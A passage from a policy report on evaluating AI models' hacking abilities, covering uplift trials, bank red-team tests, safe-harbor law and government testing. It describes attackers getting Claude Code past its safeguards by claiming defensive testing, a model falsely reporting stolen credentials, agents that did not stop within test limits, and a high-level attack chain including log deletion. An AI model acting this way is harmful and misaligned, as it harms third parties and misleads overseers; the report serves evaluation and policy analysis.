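More recent studies have told participants more about the test, but have measured less of how people behave when they receive a phishing email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) asked participants how suspicious its emails looked, because sending them to real targets would raise serious ethical concerns. In *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), 180 working Americans read messages that they knew were fictional and AI-generated. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it. The study collected 1,436 valid assessments, but none shows what the person would do if they were busy and the email seemed to come from a colleague.

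Consent can bias the result in either direction. A warning about phishing makes people more careful, so they click less. But the volunteers in the 2024 study were expecting emails from a project they had joined, which may have made them click more, so their 54% click rate is a weak estimate for ordinary employees. The comparison between AI and human experts is more reliable, because both sets of volunteers had the same expectations. An evaluator could reduce the bias by asking employees to agree to a deceptive test at some point in the next year, since most would probably have stopped watching for it by the time it came.

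Consent is less of a problem when the volunteers are the attackers. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial, run for AISI, in which half of the 157 participants had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each participant worked through exercises on prepared systems, including three complete attack chains. On the easiest chain, the completion rate with AI was 18 percentage points higher among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical experience. The differences were generally not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder chains with or without AI.

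Half of the participants with AI encountered refusals, and 40% of those had to follow up at least three times. The trial therefore shows what a novice could do with a public chatbot whose safeguards were on. The volunteers had only eight hours, while a determined criminal might keep trying for weeks.

The results went out of date quickly. When Sperisen and colleagues later gave the same challenges to AI agents, the agents solved them all for less than $20 in total. The person supervising them needed no hacking knowledge and mainly dealt with programs that had stopped responding. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that decisions about deployment and safety increasingly draw on trials of how much AI helps people. But the RAND trial took about five months, long enough for agents to go from helping with an attack to carrying it out.

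### Could an AI model take part in a bank's test?

Banks already hire professionals to attack their live systems without the defenders' knowledge, a kind of test that AI evaluators find especially hard to arrange. The Bank of England started its programme, CBEST, in 2014, and the European Central Bank published a similar framework, TIBER-EU, in 2018. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required financial firms selected by supervisors to run such tests, normally at least every three years. Firms can use TIBER-EU to meet this requirement.

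In these "intelligence-led" tests, specialists first study who is likely to attack the bank and how, and the testers then imitate those attackers. Under the DORA rules, the active attack lasts at least 12 weeks.

| Who | Role in a DORA test | Do they know about it beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| The supervisor | Selects the firm, checks the scope and follows the test | Yes |
| The bank's management | Approves the scope and authorizes the attack on the bank's own systems | Yes |
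| The control team, a small group of bank staff | Manages the test and can stop it | Yes |
| The security staff | Defend the bank as usual | No |
| Suppliers of critical services | Take part under their contracts with the bank | Only the few people who need to |

The supervisor's approval does not replace the consent of other owners. DORA requires a bank's contracts for critical services to oblige suppliers in advance to take part in these tests. If a test could harm a cloud provider's other customers, the provider can hire an outside tester itself and let several banks share the test. If the logistics firm had similar contracts, it could include its cloud host in a test, but it would still have no contract with the dentist or with the strangers who download packages from a public registry.

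An approved team could probably use an AI model as a tool, because the requirements concern the human testers. The DORA standards, for example, require a team leader with at least five years' experience and at least two other experienced testers, and CBEST uses accredited companies. A supervisor might still want to see how the team would control the model.

Persuading the control team could be harder. TIBER-EU forbids testers from endangering critical services or threatening or bribing employees, and the team would have to enforce those rules on an agent for 12 weeks. The developer would need to supply a model without its cyber classifier. The bank would have to either send details of its weaknesses to the developer's servers or run the model in its own data centre, which few developers would allow.

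These tests are meant to improve the bank's defences, so evaluators would have to adapt the scoring. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a working login, so the test still covers the later stages. Evaluators would need to record each leg-up as a failure at the earlier stage. A single bank would also provide only one attempt, and banks usually keep the results confidential. Even so, a few of these tests would help fill a large gap, because the model would have to hide for weeks from people who didn't know about the test.

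### What investigators learn from real attacks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers targeted about 30 organisations and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to automate 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. People made the most important decisions. The attackers had told Claude it was helping a security company with defensive testing, a claim the model could not check.

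The 80–90% figure measures the share of the work Claude did, which can be high even when an attack fails. Anthropic confirmed only a small number of successful intrusions. Claude also sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, so an investigator who relied on its account would have overestimated its success.

Criminals automated more of their attacks during 2026. *Google flags urgency as AI reshapes cyber threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in April, Google said fully agentic attacks had not yet been widely observed on a mass scale. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May, describes the first attacker the company had found using a zero-day exploit (one for a flaw the software's maker does not know about) that it believed AI had helped to develop.

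By November, Google was describing an intrusion with no human involvement at any stage. In *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, Otto (2026) reports that the system, which Google calls exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after each security update, infers which flaw the update fixed, then writes an exploit and runs it. Stolen data on the attackers' server pointed to French websites in media, entertainment and education. The attackers also had scripts for installing webshells, small programs that let them control a web server remotely. One script deleted webshells left by rival attackers.

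In another case, an attacker used hijacked infrastructure, which evaluators will not do. CyberInsider reports that the attacker, who was seeking money, used a group of agents to build and launch a large credential-theft operation in less than six hours. The agents ran on an organisation's compromised cloud systems, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*.

Security companies have described other groups of agents. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes one operator who used 12 agents against organisations in 11 countries, including Taiwan's emergency services. The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026) reports on a campaign that used 44. The number of agents is weak evidence of skill, since one capable agent may do better than a dozen poor ones. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, Dekel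 and Fakterman (2026) found that agents in the campaigns they tracked used standard tools and left distinct traces.

These cases give some evidence on each of the four stages that evaluators measure least.

| Stage | What the cases show | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Target research | One person with a group of agents can target organisations in many countries | Whether the person or the agents chose the targets |
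| Acquiring infrastructure | Criminals run agents on hijacked cloud systems | Whether an agent or a person did the hijacking |
| Avoiding detection | Several groups of agents left conspicuous traces | How many quieter attacks nobody noticed |
| Remote command | Automated attacks can include tools for controlling captured servers | How long attackers keep that control |

If investigators can show that an agent completed a stage by itself on a real target, they can reasonably conclude that its chance of success at that stage is above zero. But one success is consistent with a success rate of either 2% or 90%.

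### Why these cases don't give a success rate

To calculate a success rate, investigators need to count failed attacks as well as successful ones. One criminal campaign comes close to providing that count. A researcher at the security company NorForge found that an attacker had left the control panels of an AI hacking tool called Cairn open to the public. According to Beinsure's *Cyber hackers use autonomous AI agents to breach over 100 company websites* (2026), the attacker targeted more than 1,200 websites and compromised sites belonging to over 100 companies.

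Dividing 100 by 1,200 gives a success rate of about 8%, but the 100 are companies and the 1,200 are websites. The rate per website would be higher if some companies had several sites breached. As a rough check, Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026) puts the cost at about $5 per attack project, and Beinsure gives about $50 per success, which implies that about one project in ten succeeded. The two estimates may not be independent, because NorForge could have calculated the cost per success from the same totals.

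A rate of around one in ten is therefore plausible for this attacker, but it may not apply to others. The attacker may have chosen weak sites, and a break-in at a public website does not necessarily give access to the company's internal network. NorForge found the campaign because the attacker left the control panels unprotected. More careful criminals, who may also be better at breaking in, are less likely to leave such complete evidence.

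Most investigations don't provide even a rough total. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) draws on Mandiant's work for organisations that have suffered intrusions, on information from Google's Gemini models, and on its own research. Organisations don't call Mandiant about intrusions they never notice, and have little reason to call about attacks they easily block. The information from Gemini covers only the activity of people who use it.

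Agents may also appear noisier than they are because investigators are more likely to discover noisy attacks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that agents carry out 500 noisy attacks and 500 quiet ones, and that investigators discover 80% of the noisy attacks but only 5% of the quiet ones. They would find 400 noisy attacks and 25 quiet ones, so about 94% of the known attacks would be noisy, although the true share is half.

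Public figures on attackers' tools have a similar weakness. After the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws on 21 October, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, which Otto reports were probably AI-generated. Most did not work. That failure rate is useful evidence, but it is measured per exploit, and a criminal may need only one that works. Google also counted 22 exploited zero-days in August, compared with a monthly average of eight in 2025, but that total does not show how many of the attackers used AI.

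A better estimate would combine the AI company's records with the victims' logs. The company can see a criminal's instructions and the model's responses, including those from failed attempts. The logs can show whether the responses were accurate and whether anyone noticed the intruder. Together, these records could give a success rate for one criminal's attacks through one company's models, but not for criminals who run an open-weight model on their own machines.

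## Would a safe harbor for evaluators close the gap?

Bug bounties are lawful because the owner has invited the attack. Some experts want a safe harbor for uninvited research, meaning a rule or promise that shields people from legal action if they keep to stated conditions. The term covers two different protections. One is a developer's promise not to punish people who study its model. The other protects an evaluator from prosecutors and from the owner of any system the model attacks.

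Suppose a university team wants to test a commercial model's hacking ability on the logistics firm. The model's developer can promise not to close the team's account or sue the team for breaking the terms of use. But it cannot waive the rights of the firm, the dentist or the software registry.

### Protection from the developer

In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argue that developers' terms discourage honest research. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults. The leading developers' terms forbade users to bypass a model's safeguards and made no clear exception for research. The researchers knew of cases where OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest work.

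"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" proposes two commitments for developers. Under a legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue anyone who follows its disclosure rules and would treat their research as authorized under the CFAA. Under a technical safe harbor, it would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts and would restore any it suspended by mistake. In return, researchers would test only the systems the developer had listed, report flaws promptly and usually keep the details confidential for 90 days. They would also have to stop testing if they came across other people's data.

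How well a safe harbor protects researchers depends largely on who decides whether they acted in good faith. In early 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves. Longpre and colleagues wanted a standard that researchers could defend in court. They also suggested that universities and nonprofits approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse, so that a developer could not favour researchers friendly to it.

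This proposal helps people who test whether a chatbot will produce hateful or dangerous text more than it helps people who measure hacking ability. Contractors and government institutes already work under agreements with the developer. An academic team's main obstacle is the cyber classifier, which would stay on even if the developer promised not to close the team's account. As Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, the promise also covers only the developer's own civil claims, not criminal charges.

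### What developers have offered since

OpenAI widened its safe harbor to include academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In January 2026 the bug bounty platform HackerOne published a standard promise for AI research that any company on the platform can adopt. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, companies that adopt it agree not to sue researchers and to support them if someone else brings a claim over authorized work. A letter of support might help a researcher in court, but it would not stop the dentist from suing.

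Under HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, neither the company nor the researcher can decide alone whether the research was done in good faith. They should try to agree and, if they can't, look to common practice in security research. The company also can't withdraw the protection afterwards. However, adopting the safe harbor doesn't expand the list of systems that researchers may test.

Developers also give selected outsiders more access than the public gets. OpenAI's red-teaming network takes members by application, and some work as little as five to ten hours a year. Programs for vetted defenders, such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, address the filter problem by offering models with fewer restrictions, but the developer chooses who gets in.

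In autumn 2026 both companies went further. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, had received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

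An embedded evaluator can learn things that no safe harbor would reveal, such as how the developer ran its own tests. But the agreements for embedding evaluators cover only a handful of organisations, while Longpre and colleagues wanted protection for anyone who followed the rules. The agreements also do not give anyone permission to enter a third party's network.

### Does copyright law forbid jailbreaking?

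Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act prohibits getting around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, including software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers asked for an exemption to test AI systems for bias and other harmful behaviour.

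The Copyright Office's *Final Rule Published in Ninth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding* (2024) records that the Librarian rejected the proposed exemption on the Register's advice. The Register's reasoning was more favorable to researchers than that outcome. In the Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), she concluded that a jailbreak prompt (one worded to get a model to ignore its safeguards) probably does not violate section 1201, because the model processes it like any other prompt. She also concluded that opening a new account after a ban does not violate it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy welcomed the clarification but noted that it is not an exemption and that the CFAA still applies.

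Hacking evaluations also benefit from an older exemption for security research. It covers devices the researcher lawfully acquired and systems whose owner has agreed to the research. To look for flaws, an evaluator can therefore break the copy protection on a phone it has bought, although a licence may still forbid this. However, the Register would have had "significant reservations" about an exemption for servers that researchers have no right to use, partly because of the costs to third parties. She was thinking of AI companies' servers, but a dental practice would be even less able to bear those costs.

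The exemption for security research will probably continue. According to the Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), the Register intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which needs further review. Renewals would run from October 2027 to October 2030. The first comments on proposals for new or wider exemptions are due on 7 December 2026.

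### Are researchers really deterred?

The Register also doubted that section 1201 had deterred anyone. She found no specific example in the paper by Longpre and colleagues of research that someone had dropped because of the law. An artist whom Midjourney had banned for showing that its image generator copied existing works opened two more accounts and finished the project. Another team limited its tests of a Chinese chatbot because it feared for its account, not because of copyright.

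*Sticking their heads out above the parapets* (Park and Thomas, 2026) provides better evidence of deterrence in security research generally. Park and Thomas interviewed 36 researchers in the United States and the United Kingdom about 130 projects and incidents spanning more than three decades. They also interviewed eight professionals, including lawyers, who support researchers in legal trouble. According to *Above the Parapets*, a post by the advocacy group disclose.io, the interviews took 54 hours in total and ran from November 2024 to January 2026.

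Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) report in *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research* that some participants had abandoned projects, withdrawn talks or left a field. Others had kept quiet about flaws they had found, and three of these had been offered life-changing sums for their discoveries and their silence. Participants mentioned contract law far more often than any other legal risk. The CFAA came second, and the CMA ranked below copyright and defamation. Changing anti-hacking law would therefore leave the most common worry in place.

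The study shows that legal risk sometimes deters researchers, but not how often. In *Research on legal risk experiences*, Park invited volunteers who had at some point needed to think seriously about legal risk, so researchers who never worry about it are missing. Some of the incidents predate *Van Buren* and the Justice Department's current policy. The participants' legal risk came mostly from finding flaws or studying online platforms, which is different from running an AI agent. Those who had worked in both industry and universities generally felt better protected in industry, where most evaluations of hacking ability take place.

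*Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026) surveyed 90 security researchers and 22 journalists, another self-selected group. About half had received a legal threat, and 63% of those who had did not retract or change their work. But 44% of all respondents, including some who had never received a threat, said that fear of threats had affected what they did. Fear seems to influence which projects people choose more than whether they publish. That fits the suspicion that some realistic tests of AI are missing because nobody proposed them.

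### The American charging policy

The main American protection from prosecution is a chapter of the manual for federal prosecutors, the Department of Justice's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*. Since May 2022 it has told them to decline a CFAA case if the evidence shows that the defendant's conduct was, and was meant to be, good-faith security research. The definition has three parts:

- the person accesses a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw in good faith;
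- they work in a way designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public;
- they use what they learn primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

An AI evaluator would struggle to meet the first part. Someone who sends an agent into the dentist's computer wants to learn what the agent can do, not to find flaws in the computer. The evaluator could argue that the results will help protect everyone who uses such computers, which might satisfy the third part, but the word "solely" in the first leaves little room for a second purpose. HackerOne asked the department how the policy applies to AI. The company's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the wording does not necessarily cover all AI research.

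The policy is more helpful on acquiring infrastructure. Prosecutors will not bring a case just because someone broke the terms of a service that anyone can join without human approval, for example by creating fictional accounts on a hiring website. An agent that signs up for a server under an invented name would probably be safe from a federal hacking charge, unless the host had clearly told the evaluator not to use its service.

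Even a researcher who fits the definition cannot rely on the policy in court, because it creates no enforceable rights. It does not bind state prosecutors or foreign governments, and victims can still sue. The department can also change it without Congress. The policy was still on the department's website in October 2026, when *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) quoted from it.

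### Portugal's exemption

Portugal has put its protection into a statute. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, added an article to the country's cybercrime law that exempts some security research from the offences of illegal access and illegal interception. Unlike the American policy, it gives a defendant something to rely on in court. The conditions are strict:

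- the researcher's only aim is to find flaws that they did not create, and to improve security by disclosing them;
- they gain nothing financially beyond their normal pay;
- they report each flaw at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre;
- they do no more than is necessary to find the flaw, and do not disrupt a service, alter data or break data-protection law;
- they keep any data they obtain confidential, and delete it within ten days of the flaw being fixed.

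The article also bans methods including phishing and other deception of people, stealing passwords, installing malicious software and denial-of-service attacks. Most of these are routine steps in a real intrusion. The condition about money could also be a problem for a developer, because its staff may receive only their salaries but the company hopes to sell the model it is testing.

### Proposals in Britain and Germany

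The CyberUp Campaign, a group of British security companies and their supporters, wants to add a defence for security research to the CMA. Courts would weigh whether the act's benefits outweighed its harm, whether it was proportionate, what the person intended, and whether they were competent to do it. In the 2024–25 session, members of the House of Lords proposed a simpler defence for acts that were necessary to prevent or detect crime or justified in the public interest, but the government opposed it.

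Ministers have since changed their position. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at a statutory defence for researchers who find and share vulnerabilities, if they meet certain safeguards. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that Parliament has passed one. CyberUp's version might help an evaluator more than Jarvis's, because a court could count knowledge about a dangerous model as a benefit. Jarvis described a defence for people who report flaws, but an evaluator who lets an agent roam through a network is measuring how far the agent gets.

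In Germany the argument concerns the "hacker paragraphs" of the criminal code, which punish gaining access to specially protected data and preparing to do so, for example by making or obtaining tools for the purpose. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a supplier's database, which also contained other customers' data. He had used a password that he found stored in readable form in the supplier's software while fixing a problem for a client.

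The justice ministry published a draft reform that November. Access would no longer be unauthorized if the person intended to find a security flaw and report it to someone who could deal with it (the operator, the manufacturer or the federal cybersecurity office), and did only what was necessary to find it. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the draft never became law. The next coalition promised legal certainty for security research in its 2025 agreement, but no reform appears to have passed. In August 2026, *Exploring Usability and Legal Practice*, a study of people who use digital forensics in the German justice system, still described the existing law as a threat to legitimate research.

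### What would these rules allow against the logistics firm?

If an evaluator repeated the attack without anyone's consent, a developer's safe harbor would be irrelevant, because none of the systems belongs to the developer. The table gives a judgment on how the other rules would treat each act, on the generous assumption that measuring an AI agent counts as looking for security flaws. The table omits Britain because the government has published no text to apply.

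| What the agent does | US charging policy | Portugal's law | German draft of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a flaw in the booking system, proves it and stops, and the evaluator reports it | Probably protected | Protected | Protected |
| Uses the dentist's computer as a relay | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Publishes a harmless package that reports when someone installs it | Doubtful | Probably not protected | Doubtful |
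| Deceives the developer into installing it | Doubtful, and fraud law is separate | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Uses saved passwords to reach the dispatch system | Doubtful | Not protected | Probably not protected |
| Deletes log entries | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| Copies the customers' records | Probably not protected | Not protected | Probably not protected |
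| Locks the dispatch system | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |

The rules protect finding and reporting a flaw, which is the part of an attack that evaluators already measure best. Legislators are willing to excuse this work because it is useful to the owner. Once the agent has proved that it can get in, the owner usually learns little more about the flaw if the agent goes on to a second machine, so that step is hard to call necessary. But the evaluator is mainly interested in what the agent can do after it gets in.

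Moving through the network is the least clear case under the American policy. A researcher might follow a flaw to a second server to find out how serious it is, and a sympathetic prosecutor could treat that as investigating the flaw. That argument weakens with each additional machine, and weakens further if the agent stays for a month to test whether anyone detects it.

The American policy covers only the CFAA, so it does not protect evaluators who use deception from fraud charges. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) examines how deceptive methods in security research relate to American fraud law. An evaluator who takes no money or property has a good defense to a fraud charge, but would have to rely on that defense.

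If the firm consents, the evaluator doesn't need a safe harbor for the firm's own systems. It would need one only for outsiders' property, such as the dentist's computer, and these rules don't protect evaluators there.

### Objections, and how far the replies go

When the Lords debated their amendment in 2025, the science minister, Patrick Vallance, objected on behalf of the British government that a defence could give criminals a loophole. The worry is realistic, since the state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage had told the model it was doing defensive testing. In reply to a similar objection, Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbor should depend on what people did rather than who they claim to be. A criminal who has sold the data, or never reported the flaw, could not meet the conditions. This reply works less well for an intruder whom the police catch on the first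 day, before any report is due. Requiring evaluators to file a plan with an authority beforehand would deal with most of these cases.

System owners, by contrast, complain that their staff cannot tell a researcher from a criminal during an intrusion. Glen Mangham, who broke into Facebook's computers, said he was looking for weaknesses and meant to report them, but Facebook still had to investigate the intrusion as an attack. A legislature could address this by excusing the researcher from punishment but not from paying the owner's costs. That seems fair, although small academic teams could face claims they could not afford.

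When they test AI agents, evaluators may be unable to keep the promises that a safe harbor requires. A human tester who agrees to stop at the first customer record can do so, but an agent may not stop, as the incidents of July 2026 showed. The evaluator would then lose its protection just when it was most needed. Clear instructions help a great deal, as AISI's simulated supply-chain tests showed, and live monitoring should reduce the risk further. But even rare failures matter if each could harm someone outside the test.

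Those incidents have also made it harder to win political support for a safe harbor. ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) reports that the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told lawmakers he opposed giving AI laboratories a "liability exemption". Supporters of a safe harbor could answer that they want to protect only planned tests with strict limits, but voters may not see much difference between those tests and accidents.

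Some lawyers doubt that evaluators face much risk of federal prosecution. Leonard Bailey, who helped develop the Justice Department's 2022 charging policy, told Johnson that he would not turn to the CFAA, as it now stands, for hacks by escaped agents. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, suggested in September that the bureau would concentrate on people who create models to commit crimes. But these reassurances concern accidents. An evaluator who deliberately sends an agent into a stranger's computer intends the access, so neither Bailey's doubts nor the charging policy would help much.

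The harmless package remains the best candidate for a new law. A legislature could permit it if the registry agreed, the evaluator filed its plan in advance, and the package did nothing except report that someone had installed it and then remove itself. The test would still run code on the computers of people who had not agreed to it, so legislators might reasonably refuse.

Evaluators can do part of this test without waiting for them. In 2021 the security researcher Alex Birsan described uploading harmless packages to public registries under names that companies used for their own internal components. The companies' systems fetched his versions by mistake, and his code ran inside more than 35 organisations, including Apple and Microsoft. He had chosen companies that allowed security testing, through bug bounty programmes or private agreements. An evaluator could let an agent try the same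 method on companies that had agreed to it. The risk to strangers would be small, because they would have no reason to install packages with those names. The result would show whether the agent can fool a company's software, but not how many people it can mislead with a name that looks familiar.

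## What can governments test that others cannot?

Police forces and intelligence agencies can sometimes lawfully enter a computer without the owner's consent, which no safe harbor for researchers would allow. In April 2021, for example, a federal court in Texas let the FBI access hundreds of privately owned email servers to remove webshells that hackers had installed. An agency with that power could in theory test an AI agent on machines that other evaluators must leave alone. The two government bodies best known for testing AI models, CAISI and AISI, probably don't have that power.

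### The American exemption

Subsection (f) of the CFAA exempts lawfully authorized investigative, protective and intelligence activity by law enforcement agencies and federal intelligence agencies, but it gives them no new powers. The FBI still needed a warrant to enter the email servers, and the exemption meant only that carrying out the warrant was not a crime. A judge can issue a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, but not to find out how well an AI model can hack.

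CAISI is part of NIST, which develops technical standards. CAISI describes its work with industry as testing, collaborative research and developing best practices. The exemption depends on which agency acts as well as on what it does, so CAISI's tests may not qualify even if they count as "protective". CAISI is neither a police force nor an intelligence agency, so it probably needs the owner's consent, just as a university would.

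The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence from computers and communications, is in a better position. If it lawfully used an AI agent to spy on a foreign ministry, it would also learn how well the agent performed. The legal basis for an operation meant only to measure the agent is less clear. The NSA could argue that testing its tools is part of gathering intelligence, but no public ruling has decided the question.

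American law has one exemption written for tests, in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It lets officials test surveillance equipment on people who have not consented, if asking them would be unreasonable. The test must be no longer or broader than necessary and must not target any particular person's communications. When it ends, officials must destroy whatever they intercepted. The exemption would not cover an AI agent that hijacks a relay or locks a dispatch system, but Congress could use it as a model for an exemption for AI evaluations.

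### British warrants

Section 10 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* preserves powers that other British legislation grants. It originally protected powers of inspection, search and seizure. Since 2015 it has also covered, in England and Wales, any other enactment that authorizes or requires the conduct.

For intelligence agencies, the main power of this kind is the equipment interference warrant under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. A minister normally issues the warrant and a senior judge approves it. The hacking must be proportionate and necessary for a purpose such as national security. Police forces can obtain similar warrants to deal with serious crime.

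The 2016 Act explicitly allows a targeted warrant to cover equipment used to test, maintain or develop the ability to obtain information by interfering with equipment. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, might therefore be able to get a warrant to test whether an AI agent can copy data from someone else's machine. It would have to explain why it could not use a machine of its own, which would be difficult if it only wanted to know whether the agent could take over an ordinary office computer like the dentist's. The warrant could not cover a test that locked a system for ransom, because the interference must be intended to obtain information.

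AISI belongs to a civilian department and cannot apply for these warrants. The NCSC, the UK's cyber-defence agency, is part of GCHQ, which can. An agency that holds a warrant can have other people help carry it out, so AISI's staff could perhaps help GCHQ run a test, though there is no public sign that they have.

### Does the CMA bind the Crown?

AISI might also argue that the CMA does not apply to it. British courts presume that an Act does not bind the Crown, which includes central government departments, except by express words or necessary implication. The CMA has no clause on the subject. In 2017 the UK Supreme Court relied on this presumption to hold that the ban on smoking in enclosed public places did not bind the Crown, and so did not apply in state-run prisons.

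Later legislation, however, suggests that the CMA does bind the Crown. The 2016 Act requires intelligence agencies to get a warrant for certain hacking that they think would otherwise be an offence under the CMA. GCHQ is part of the Crown, so this requirement would make little sense if the CMA did not bind the Crown. A court might conclude that Parliament always meant the CMA to do so, although later Acts are only indirect evidence of what Parliament meant in 1990.

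No court appears to have decided the question. Even if a court sided with AISI, the owner of a damaged system could still sue, because the Crown can be liable for its employees' civil wrongs. The answer probably doesn't matter for the July 2026 incident, because AISI's staff lacked the knowledge that the CMA's main offences require.

| Body | Basis for entering a computer without the owner's consent | Could it cover a test of an AI model? |
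|---|---|---|
| CAISI | None apparent | No |
| FBI | A warrant, with the CFAA exemption | Only as a by-product of an investigation |
| NSA | Its intelligence powers, with the CFAA exemption | Possibly |
| AISI | None apparent, unless the CMA does not bind the Crown | Doubtful |
| GCHQ, including the NCSC | An equipment interference warrant | Possibly, if no machine of its own would do |

### The review under Executive Order 14409

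Most government tests run on the government's own machines and need no exemption. The newest arrangement is a voluntary review that President Trump ordered in June 2026 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA (the civilian cyber-defence agency) 60 days to create classified tests of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

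Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute. The order rules out any compulsory licence for releasing a model, and the center says developers can apparently release one over the government's objections.

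A month is long enough for many runs on a range like Zero Energy, but too short for a 12-week attack like those in European banks' tests.

The law firm HSF Kramer doubts that the review is really voluntary. Anthropic had shown the government its new model before release and worked with officials on the risks, but Commerce still imposed the June licence requirement. The administration also reportedly asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 in stages. A developer may therefore fear a sudden restriction if it refuses a review, although cooperating did not protect Anthropic from one.

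Officials finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. The tests and the threshold for covered models are classified. The framework itself is unclassified, but a White House official told reporters "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details. It was unclear whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. This matters to AISI because it depends on American developers for early access.

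The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants to see it. Stan (2026) adds in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A small developer may not know whether the framework covers its next model, even though its largest competitors have read the rules.

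Semafor reported that people expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way. No results from the review appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether it tests any of the neglected stages, such as avoiding detection. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review will have gaps if major developers decline to join or the criteria are too narrow. Federal systems that hold sensitive details of many models could also attract attackers.

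### What CAISI has published

CAISI tests models under agreements with their developers. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to give NIST access to major new models before and after release. In May 2026 CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki's *News CAISI Google Microsoft xAI May 2026* (2026). The Congressional Research Service notes that the earlier agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

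In late 2024 CAISI's predecessor and AISI jointly published pre-release tests of two American models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Four later reports all concern Chinese models. The last, on Kimi K3, covers a joint test with AISI. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models on hacking.

| Model | When CAISI tested or reported on it | Finding |
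|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind the best American models on almost every benchmark, with the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | About eight months behind the leading American models overall |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Hacking ability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released about four months earlier |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Well behind the leading American models on hacking |

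GLM-5.2 performed level with the older Claude Opus 4.5 in AISI's range tests, while CAISI (2026) rated it slightly higher. When evaluators publish their results, outsiders can notice such differences and ask whether they come from the tasks, the token budgets or the supporting software.

In June, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Gizmodo's summary of that report names Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, as one of the officials responsible. In the *CAISI Letter* (2026), Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and the White House science adviser to let CAISI work alongside the NSA and publish where possible. He argued that published findings help other researchers, and praised CAISI's work on security flaws in Chinese models.

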